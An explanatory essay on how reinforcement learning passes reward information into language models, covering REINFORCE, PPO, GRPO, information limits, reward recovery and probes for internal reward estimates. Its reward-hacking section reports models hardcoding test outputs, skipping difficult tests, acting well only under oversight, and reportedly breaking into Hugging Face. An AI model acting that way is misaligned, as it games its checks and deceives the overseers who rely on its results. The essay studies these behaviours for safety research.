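# What a language model can learn about a reward it never observes

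## Where the reward goes during training

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it to predict text that people have written. Most then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a process outside the model gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The reward goes to the training code, which adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In the usual setup, the model never reads the reward.

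A model that never observes its reward could still learn facts about it. The model's weight updates depend on the reward, some of what the model observes may correlate with it, and people have published a great deal about how companies train language models. How much the model learns matters for a dispute in AI safety over whether this kind of training produces systems that pursue reward for its own sake. It also matters for the practical worry that a model working for its score may behave well only where it expects to be scored.

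The *policy* is the model seen as a rule that turns an input text into probabilities over outputs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training with random rewards, writes the probability of a whole answer as the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final output. The *context* is everything the policy can read while it acts, including the prompt, its own earlier output and the results of any tools it calls. The *grader* is whatever computes the reward.

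Graders can be very simple. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The grader uses a pattern-matching rule to extract the final answer from the response, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the grader runs the submitted code against tests and commonly returns 1 only if every test passes. An explanation of an idea in economics has no single right answer, so developers use a reward model, a separate network trained to predict human ratings.

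### One training step in order

A step begins when the training code feeds a prompt to the policy. The policy computes probabilities for the next token, and the code draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the context. This repeats until the policy produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

Once the text is finished, the grader scores it, often using material the policy never had, such as a reference answer or hidden tests. The training code subtracts a baseline, the policy's usual score, to get the advantage. It then computes the change to each weight that would make the sampled tokens more probable, scales that change by the advantage, and applies it.

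In Lambert's short code example for this last stage, one line adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, the next multiplies that sum by the advantage, and a third computes the gradient. The reward enters on the second line, through the advantage, after the network has produced its probabilities. The next episode starts with slightly different weights and a fresh context.

### The update rule

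The simplest version of the rule is more than thirty years old. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name REINFORCE to a class of algorithms that, in present-day notation, change the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the sampled answer, $\theta$ the weights, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy gave to that answer. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, has one entry per weight, which gives the direction to move that weight to make $y$ more likely after $x$. This gradient depends only on the model and the text. The middle factor, reward minus baseline, is a single number. The update makes the answer more likely if this number is positive, makes it less likely if it is negative, and leaves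 the weights unchanged if it is zero. The learning rate $\alpha$ is a small positive number that keeps each step short. Williams's name for the method is an acronym for the same product: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility".

A short derivation explains why the reward appears only as a multiplier. Training aims to raise the average reward on a prompt,

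$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

The weights appear in $\pi_\theta$ but not in $r$, so the derivative acts on the probabilities alone. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \,\nabla \log \pi$, the result is an average that the code can estimate from samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The training code needs only the value of the reward for the answers the policy gave. It never computes a gradient through the grader, so the grader can be a program, a person or a coin flip. *Probe with Participation Trophies* relies on this to train with random rewards. The procedure is the ordinary one, except that the reward carries no information about whether the response was correct. In any episode, a model trained with random rewards gets the same prompt as a model trained with a grader that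 rewards correct answers.

In Williams's equations, each unit draws its output from a distribution that depends on its input and its weights, and the reward $r$ appears only in the formula for changing the weights. The reward is therefore not an input to the network, although Williams describes it as "delivered to the net" at the end of an episode.

### A worked update

Suppose the prompt is "Is 91 a prime number? Answer yes or no." The right answer is no, since 91 is 7 times 13. For simplicity, let a single weight $w$ control the choice, with the probability of "no" equal to $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w})$. If $w = -0.847$, the policy answers "no" 30% of the time. Williams shows that in this two-action case, the direction is $1 - p$ after a "no" and $-p$ after a "yes".

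This example uses a learning rate of 1, far larger than anyone would use in practice, and a baseline of 0.3, the average reward this policy earns on this prompt. If the policy samples "no", the grader returns 1, so the advantage is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The direction is also 0.7, so $w$ rises by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the probability of "no" goes from 30% to 41%.

| Quantity | Value | In the model's context? |
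|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Is 91 a prime number? Answer yes or no." | Yes |
| Sampled answer | "no" | It would be, for any later token in the same answer |
| Reference answer | "no" | No, only the grader has it |
| Reward | 1 | No |
| Baseline | 0.3 | No |
| Advantage | 0.7 | No |
| Change in $w$ | +0.49 | No, but it shapes the next episode |

If the policy had sampled "yes" instead, the reward would have been 0, the advantage −0.3 and the direction −0.3. Their product is +0.09, so the probability of "no" would still have risen, to 32%. The average change in $w$, weighted by how often each answer is drawn, is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Without a baseline, a "no" would move $w$ by 0.7 and a "yes" would not move it, so the average would still be 0.21. The baseline makes the steps vary less without changing their average.

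When the code next presents the same question, the policy will answer "no" more often, even though its input text will be exactly the same as before.

### What PPO and GRPO change

The algorithms that developers use on language models refine this rule. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a method for taking several gradient steps on one batch of samples without wrecking the policy. PPO compares the current probability of each sampled action with its probability at the time of sampling, and stops pushing once the ratio of the two has changed by more than a set limit, such as 20%, in the direction the advantage favors. In the example above, the push toward "no" would stop once its probability had passed 36%. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the method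 averaged 0.82 with a 20% limit and −0.39 with no limit.

PPO usually takes its baseline from a value function, a learned predictor of the reward still to come. For language models, Lambert describes it as an additional copy of the model that makes a prediction at every token, so different tokens of one answer can get different advantages. The value function learns from the reward much more directly than the policy does, because the reward supplies the target for its predictions. Even so, its input is the text, not the reward, and the training code computes the error in its predictions. Schulman and colleagues also allow the policy and the value function to share weights and train on a combined loss, in which case training pushes the policy's own network toward predicting its reward.

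GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model, does without the value function. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out the version for tasks with a checkable answer. The policy samples a group of answers to one prompt, a verifier marks each 1 or 0, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

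where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Suppose the policy answers the question about 91 four times, once with "no" and three times with "yes". The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the "no" gets an advantage of 1.73 and each "yes" gets −0.58. The average of the four updates moves $w$ by 0.43 and raises the probability of "no" to about 40%. If all four answers had been "yes", every reward would have equaled the mean, so the rewards on that prompt would not have changed the weights.

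Many training recipes also penalize the policy for drifting from a frozen copy of the original model. Some subtract the penalty from the reward, and others add it to the loss. The training code does all of this between grading the output and computing the gradient, without adding anything to the prompt.

### Ringer's picture of training from the inside

In the account Sam Ringer gives in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), a model acts over a number of episodes, a reward function then scores the actions, and gradient descent changes the model's parameters so that good actions become more likely. People often explain reinforcement learning by analogy with a dog that likes biscuits, learns that sitting brings them, and so sits. Ringer argued that this analogy misdescribes the mechanism.

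Ringer then describes training from the model's perspective, supposing purely for demonstration that the model is conscious. It wakes in an environment with no memories, takes a series of actions, and suddenly falls unconscious. When it wakes again, it has no memories, but its cognition has shifted slightly so that some actions come more readily than before. It never receives a reward. Ringer suggests that a closer analogy would be to ask a hundred dogs to sit, breed the ones that do and kill the ones that don't. This produces a dog that sits on command, even though no dog was ever given a biscuit. Ringer advises thinking of reward as a way of selecting among models rather than as an incentive.

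The selection view makes one well-known result less puzzling. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later tested the agent with the coin on the left, it kept running right. On the selection view, training reinforced any policy that reached the coin, and "always go right" had reached it as well as "go to the coin". On the incentive view, the agent would seem to have wanted the coin during training and then, mysteriously, something else.

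Ringer offers the post as a restatement of part of Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, which renames reward a "cognition-updater". The post accurately describes policy-gradient training on text, but not agents designed to receive reward as an observation. Its breeding analogy is also imperfect, because a breeder chooses among many finished animals, while gradient descent alters one network by small steps and can reach only the policies those steps lead to. The model has "no memories" in the sense that it has no record of earlier episodes to consult, but those episodes changed its weights, and weights can store facts, such as the capital of France.

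Ringer goes further and says that any goal a model learns will be something other than "get more reward", because the model does not see the reward. That does not follow from the mechanism alone, since not seeing the reward does not determine which concepts a model has learned elsewhere or what training may attach to them. Ringer's revised account of the danger allows for a model that pursues an internal goal closely correlated with the reward a human overseer would give.

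### Three meanings of "learning about its reward"

When people say that a model has learned about its reward, they may mean that it behaves as the reward favors. After the update above, the policy answers "no" more often, which we can confirm by counting its answers. This is the only kind of learning that the policy gradient directly optimizes, and it requires little of the model. On the training levels, the CoinRun agent did everything its reward favored simply by having a habit of running right.

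They may instead mean that the network contains an internal quantity that tracks the reward. Some combination of the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes a text might be high when the answer is likely to earn a 1 and low when it is likely to earn a 0. PPO with shared weights explicitly trains the network to compute such a quantity. GRPO's objective has no term for one, though one might form anyway if it helped the policy answer well. Researchers have to measure inside the network to find it, and then test whether it affects what the model does.

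A model may also hold beliefs about the process that assigns the reward, such as that a program compares its answer with a stored one, that hidden tests exist, or that the grader prefers long answers. It could pick up many such beliefs from pretraining text before reinforcement learning begins, when its behavior does not yet fit the reward at all. It could also behave exactly as the reward favors without holding any of these beliefs. To test whether a belief influences behavior, researchers can change the belief and see whether the behavior changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses this method.

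### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking and reward-seeking sound alike but fall on different sides of this division. Meinke (2026), in a December post titled *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, complains of "too many conversations" in which people confuse them. Reward hacking is behavior that earns high reward in ways the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on that reasoning, which requires beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues, including Meinke, use a somewhat wider definition of reward-seeking that also covers a model acting on such beliefs without putting them into words. The wider definition is safer, since a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its actions.

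A model can hack a reward without seeking it, or the reverse. Meinke's example of hacking without seeking comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. It had no concept of a grader. Højmark and colleagues describe a similar case in a language model, which marks difficult tests to be skipped. It does this out of narrow habit, without considering how anyone will score the result.

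In Meinke's other three cases, a model has a coding task. In one, the model sees that it could hardcode the outputs that the unit tests check for, but writes proper code because it reasons that some other grader would probably catch the hardcoding. This is reward-seeking without hacking. In another, the model considers hardcoding the outputs, concludes that this would score higher, and does it, which is both reward-seeking and hacking. In the last, the model solves the task as intended without ever considering the score, which is neither.

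The model that feared a second grader was checking its work and the model that never thought about grading hand in the same work, so they get the same score. Meinke expects them to behave differently later. A competent reward-seeker behaves well under oversight and stops when it predicts that graders are absent, hackable or imperfect. Meinke cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and argues that training had surely never rewarded that act, so the models must have arrived at it by pursuing reward in general. The argument is weaker if it rests only on the act being new, because a habit of getting around obstacles, reinforced over thousands of ordinary tasks, could also lead to a break-in that nobody had rewarded. Choosing between the two explanations requires knowing what the models believed about their grader and whether those beliefs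 drove the act.

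## How much about the reward the weight updates can carry

The reward scales every weight update, so a trained model can contain some information about its grader. Researchers can put an upper limit on the amount and work out which facts about the reward remain in the model after training.

### At most one bit per episode

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. When one answer is likelier than the other, learning which is true is worth less than a bit on average. If a policy passes a fraction $p$ of its attempts at a task, a pass-or-fail reward conveys at most

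$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2 (1-p)$$

bits per episode. This comes to one bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%, and 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%.

The essay *bits per sample* uses this formula to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining. Suppose a model has to continue "The sky is" and gives "blue" a probability of 0.001%. In pretraining, the text supplies the right word, which conveys 16.6 bits because the model gave it so little probability. In reinforcement learning, the model almost always samples a wrong word, such as "halcyon", and scores 0, so each attempt conveys less than 0.0002 bits on average.

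Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study of cheap fine-tuning by an AI company, makes the argument more formal. It treats an episode as a message about an unknown reward function $R$. The REINFORCE update $G$ is the product of $S$, the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled text, and the advantage $A$. The policy wrote the text without access to $R$, so for anyone who already knows the training history $h$, $S$ adds no information about $R$. It follows that

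$$I(G; R \mid h) \;\le\; I(A; R \mid S, h) \;\le\; H(A)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. An advantage that can take $B$ different values has an entropy $H(A)$ of at most $\log_2 B$ bits, however large the model is. A reward model that returned one of 256 scores could convey up to 8 bits per episode. If the policy always fails, the advantage is always zero and the episode conveys nothing.

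At one bit per attempt, the reward can convey at most a small amount of information over a whole training run. In one run, Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, for a maximum of 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, for a maximum of about 660 kilobytes. Thinking Machines notes that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradients. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict its observations could extract much more from each episode.

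Developers can also pass information about a verifier to a model by choosing which model to keep. *Probe with Participation Trophies* proves that training on random rewards carries no information about the real verifier if the starting model and the other inputs are independent of it. If developers then use the real verifier to pick the best of eight such runs, the choice adds at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. According to the paper, even 3 bits can accompany a large difference in score.

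### What a few bits can do

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze an open model with seven billion weights and used GRPO to train just 13 added numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The model's accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the 13 numbers to reproduce given solutions, raised accuracy to only 83%. GRPO changed nothing else in the model, so the trained model can contain at most 208 bits about its grader that the original model lacked.

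Morris and colleagues explain the gap by what each method has to store. In reinforcement learning, features of the text that go with high reward keep getting pushed in the same direction, while the pushes on other features cancel out over many samples. Supervised fine-tuning has to absorb both the useful and the incidental features of the solutions it is given, because nothing marks which are which. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, adds that pretraining has already supplied most of the skill, so reinforcement learning has to move the weights only a short way in a precise direction. Reinforcement learning from scratch, as with agents that learned Atari games, needs vastly more practice.

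A short message can have a large effect if it selects something the model already contains. The source code of a typical grader wouldn't fit in 208 bits, but 208 bits might be enough to make a model rely more on a concept from pretraining, such as what a test suite usually checks.

The one-bit limit also applies only to information about the reward function. The gradient depends on the whole sampled text, so a single pass can reinforce a long answer. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much of this text a model retains in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They trained the same small set of added weights on 2,000 sums of three-digit numbers, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO, and both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. They then counted how many fewer bits the model needed to encode the training answers than unseen ones, and subtracted the gap they found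 in models trained on other sums. Supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its examples, and GRPO stored about 57. GRPO could store this information because the model already produced most of the right answers, and the update reinforced the full answer each time it did.

### What the updates leave out

The training code transforms the reward before using it, which discards some information. Subtracting the average reward removes any constant added to every reward, so a grader that returns 101 for a pass and 100 for a fail produces the same advantages as one that returns 1 and 0. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which removes the reward's scale.

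| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 10, 0, 0, 10 | 5 | 5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 7, 5, 5, 7 | 6 | 1 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that with groups of two answers, the advantages preserve only the order of the rewards. The better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or 100. In larger groups, the advantages also preserve the relative spacing of the rewards, so rewards of 0, 1 and 10 give different advantages from rewards of 0, 9 and 10. But GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt separately, so a prompt whose answers differ little in reward can affect the weights as much as one whose answers differ greatly.

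Equal scores give advantages of zero, so a prompt the model always solves produces the same advantages as one it always fails. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a method for detecting which prompts a developer used in training. The method works best on prompts where training visibly changed the model's behavior and worst on those the model had already mastered or never learned to solve.

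The grader also scores only the answers that the policy produces. Two graders that give the same score to every sampled answer will produce identical weights, given the same random draws, even if they score all other answers differently. One might award a million points for deleting the tests and the other might deduct a million, but if the policy never deletes the tests during training, this difference doesn't affect the model. Whether the model later deletes tests will depend on how it generalizes from the behavior that training rewarded.

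Tan and colleagues tested a version of this by planting secrets in their training data, such as a two-digit code for an invented user. The code appeared only as the right answer to a question, never in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, and GRPO stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the data, at most 10 of the policy's 1,536 guesses were correct. The policy never guessed a planted eight-digit number, so it never received a reward for one.

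### Reward functions that lead to the same policy

Even someone with unlimited samples from a trained policy could not always work out the reward function behind it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) groups together reward functions that lead to exactly the same result. It uses a standard model of decision-making in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and gets a reward for each move. When a language model writes an answer, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

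How much a policy reveals about the reward depends on what training optimized. A policy that purely maximizes reward shows which actions are best, but not by how much. If one grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and another gives 1 and 0.99, the best policy for both is to always answer correctly. A policy is more informative if training also rewards the agent for keeping some randomness. The worse an action is, the less often this policy takes it, so its probabilities reflect the sizes of the differences in reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that this policy determines the reward function up to two kinds of change. Someone who sees only samples of its behavior also learns nothing about the reward for moves that can never occur.

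One kind of change is potential shaping. Assign every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, with zero for a finished answer, and change the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Over a complete answer the added terms cancel, except for $-\Phi$ of the prompt, which is the same for every answer to that prompt. Take the question of whether 91 is prime, ignore discounting, and let $\Phi$ be 0.5 once the text contains "7 × 13" and 0 before that. The new grader pays 0.5 as soon as the factorization appears and takes 0.5 back at the end. It looks like a grader that rewards showing the work, but every complete answer earns the same total as before, so the best policy is also the same.

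The other kind of change moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping their average fixed. Suppose a model can call a tool that works half the time. A grader that gives 1 when the tool works and 0 when it fails leads to the same policy as a grader that gives 0.5 for every call. If someone then makes the tool fully reliable, the first grader gives 1 for every call, while the second still gives 0.5. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever a new environment responds to actions differently from the training environment, reward functions that fit the training behavior perfectly can assign those actions any average reward.

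### Recovering a reward from two models

Differences in reward between answers to the same prompt can survive, and under the right conditions a short formula recovers them. It applies to training with a penalty for drifting from the frozen original model, called the reference model and written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. For each prompt $x$, training maximizes

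$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, consider the candidate

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

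$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

If we substitute this expression for $r$ in the objective, the terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) states the same result and traces it to work by Donsker and Varadhan in 1975.

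The expression for $r$ gives the reward of any answer, up to a constant for each prompt, from the probabilities that the two models assign to it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds a training method on this formula. Its data consists of human choices between two answers to the same prompt. The usual statistical model of such choices depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the unknown $Z(x)$ cancels, and developers can fit the policy to the choices without training a separate reward model. The formula also works without human ratings, and *LaSeR* (2025) applies it to a verifier that returns 0 or 1.

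Suppose that the reference model answers some request with a long reply half the time and a short one half the time, and that after training the policy gives the long reply 88% of the time. The implied difference in reward is

$$\beta \log \frac{0.88}{0.5} - \beta \log \frac{0.12}{0.5} = \beta \log \frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2\beta$$

With $\beta = 1$, the rewards could have been 2 and 0, or 7 and 5:

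| | Long reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability after training | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 0.57 | −1.43 |
| Reward if $\beta \log Z$ is 1.43 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward if $\beta \log Z$ is 6.43 | 7 | 5 |

Someone who had only the two models could not tell which row is right. Rafailov and colleagues proved that reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. Someone who also did not know $\beta$ could not recover the scale of the rewards either, since rewards of 0.2 and 0 with $\beta = 0.1$ would have given the same 88%.

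### When the formula holds

The formula describes the optimum, and training may stop well short of it. The worked update on the question about 91 raised the probability of "no" from 30% to 41%, which implies a reward difference of $0.49\beta$, while the actual difference was 1. That update also had no KL penalty, so the formula has no value of $\beta$ to use. Further training would have pushed the probability toward 100% and the implied difference toward infinity, while the grader kept returning 1 and 0.

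Developers omit the penalty or make it tiny. Morris and colleagues used none for their word problems and a coefficient of 0.001 for harder mathematics. With an ordinary KL penalty at that coefficient, and rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy would multiply the original odds of a right answer by $e^{1000}$, which no real run could reach.

The reference model must also give each answer a nonzero probability, or the ratio is undefined. Language models do this for nearly every string, so the formula also returns numbers for answers that the policy never sampled and the grader never scored. Those numbers reflect how the network generalized.

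The formula fails for standard GRPO even if training converges. Vojnovic and Yun showed that GRPO's penalty acts on the policy like the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two models. At convergence, the policy equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times $1/(1 - a/\beta)$, where $a$ is the answer's average advantage, instead of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times an exponential of the reward. If two answers start at 50% each, each group has two samples, and $\beta = 0.04$ (the default they cite from a widely used training library), the better answer ends up at 98%, whether the rewards were 1 and 0 or 100 and 0. Putting 98% into the formula gives a reward difference of 0.16, which is wrong in both cases. Vojnovic and Yun found that using the ordinary KL penalty and not dividing by the standard deviation essentially restores the exponential form.

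### Reading rewards out of trained models

Researchers have reconstructed useful rewards from trained models without checking all of these conditions. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, assumed that they could sample from a model before and after training on human preferences but could not see the reward model. For each prompt, they mixed one response from the trained model with several from the original, and trained a separate network to pick out the trained model's response. This network's learned scores approximate the log-ratio in the formula.

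Beigi and colleagues reconstructed the reward in three settings where models were known to game it, including one where the reward favored long answers. The reconstructed scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward. New policies trained on the reconstructed reward won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with the original policies. This is good evidence that the behavior of two models can reveal much of what a grader favored on ordinary outputs. The researchers acknowledge that several reward functions can explain the same policy, and they do not claim to recover the exact one used in training.

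Quirks of a grader can also reach the policy in weakened form. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) designed a test to let outsiders detect whether a company had trained on private documents. They planted feedback that favored an odd pattern, such as a string of emoji, whenever a document contained a rare marker. The planted examples made up 1% of the data for a reward model, which then graded a policy. They then checked whether the marker raised the probability the policy assigned to the pattern. On a question-answering task, the test caught 67% of the policies that had trained on the documents, while wrongly flagging at most 10% of the others. The test had only 50 policies of each kind, and the uncertainty range for the 67% is 33% to 77%. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning weakens the biases a policy picks up from a reward model but doesn't remove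 them.

### What the policy itself can use

To use the formula in the paper by Rafailov and colleagues, a person needs both the trained model and the reference model, and has to run each on the same finished answer. The policy has only its current weights. Its context contains neither the reference model nor the probabilities that the policy gives to its own words. So despite the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", the formula does not show that a trained model knows its reward or could look it up while deciding what to write. Whether the policy computes some internal estimate of its reward is a separate question.

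The same kind of calculation also works on models that no grader scored. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) recovers a reward for every token from models trained only to imitate demonstrations. If a developer fine-tuned a model on sonnets, comparing it with the original would give sonnets a high "reward", even though nobody had scored any poems.

Even when there was a grader, the recovered number does not show how the grader worked. A difference of $2\beta$ in favor of long replies could come from a rule that counts words or from human raters who like detail. If both graders gave the same scores to the same samples, training would produce identical weights, and the model could not determine from those weights which grader was used.

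## Whether a trained model represents its reward internally

A policy does not have access to the log-ratio that lets a person with two models recover a reward, but it might compute its own estimate of the reward. Researchers have looked for such estimates inside trained models.

### Training a policy to predict its reward

PPO's value function predicts the reward still to come. When it is a separate copy of the model, it affects the policy only through the advantage. When it shares layers with the policy, one network computes two outputs from the same internal features. One output gives the probability of each possible next token, and the other, the value head, gives a single number, the predicted reward.

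Write $h(s)$ for the shared features after the text $s$, and let the value head compute $V(s) = v \cdot h(s)$, where $v$ is a list of learned weights. If the episode goes on to earn a reward $R$, the code penalizes the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(V(s) - R)^2$. Gradient descent on this error pushes the shared features in the direction

$$\Delta h(s) \propto (R - V(s))\, v$$

This push is along $v$, the direction that raises the prediction, whatever text the policy sampled, and it stops once the prediction matches the reward. So the reward is now a training target for features that the policy also uses.

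The value head's error is smallest when it predicts the average reward of the answers that could follow. If 30% of the policy's answers correctly state that 91 is not prime, the value head's output after the prompt should approach 0.3. In a longer answer, the output should jump toward 1 once the text contains "91 = 7 × 13". The policy could use that jump to decide whether to keep checking. But the output would be the same whether a program or a person marked the answer, so the policy can't learn from it who or what the grader is.

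GRPO has no value head, so if a GRPO-trained model contains an estimate of its reward, that estimate must have come from earlier training or developed because it helped the model produce good answers.

### Estimates of success in models without a value head

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, offer a theoretical reason to expect an estimate. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness, the best policy satisfies

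$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau}$$

where $Q^*$ is the value of choosing token $a$, $V^*$ is the value of the text so far, and $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. They present this as motivation, not proof, and it is fairly weak motivation, because the policy depends only on differences. If two possible tokens have values of 0.95 and 0.85 in one situation and 0.15 and 0.05 in another, the policy chooses between them with the same probabilities in both. It does not need to know whether it is likely to succeed.

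Their measurements are more persuasive. They trained a probe, a small separate network that uses a model's activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes) to predict whether its answer will be correct. The probe worked about as well after they removed more than 99% of its inputs. They call the remaining inputs value neurons.

The probe reached an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions before the models had written any of their answers. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the probe on both sets. Much of the probe's score at that stage may therefore come from how hard the question looks. By the end of the answer, the probe mostly scored above 0.8.

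Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time of a seven-billion-parameter model. Averaged over four layers, this reduced its accuracy on competition mathematics from 75% to 20%, while zeroing random neurons left it at about 75%. In one of these layers, the same intervention hardly affected factual recall. The model needs these neurons to reason, but perhaps not because they estimate success. The researchers warn that some may be coordinates with unusually large activations, whose removal could damage the computation for other reasons.

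Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in a Stanford course project titled *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, measured how well a model's activations predict whether its answer is correct, before and after reinforcement learning. They used a half-billion-weight model and the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained the model with RLOO, which, like GRPO, takes its baseline from the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. At the point where the model finished reasoning, a linear probe (a weighted sum of activations) predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.904 before reinforcement learning and 0.980 afterward. At random points in the reasoning, its AUROC was 0.562 both times.

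The estimate also fell when the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In the 490 responses where this happened, a probe trained on the points where an answer begins gave an average score of 0.86 at the first answer and 0.15 at the last. The researchers found no sign that the model still internally represented its abandoned answer as the right one.

Both studies trained the probe on labels of right and wrong answers, so neither can distinguish an estimate of reward from an estimate of correctness. The Countdown grader gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in a readable format, and 0 for an unreadable one. A representation of the reward should therefore differ between the two kinds of failure, but the researchers did not test for this.

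### Reading an estimate and using it

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Yeung and Ramaswamy tested for this by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it writes. If the model relied on the probe's direction to judge its answers, adding that direction should have changed the model's accuracy. The effect on accuracy was no different from that of adding random directions.

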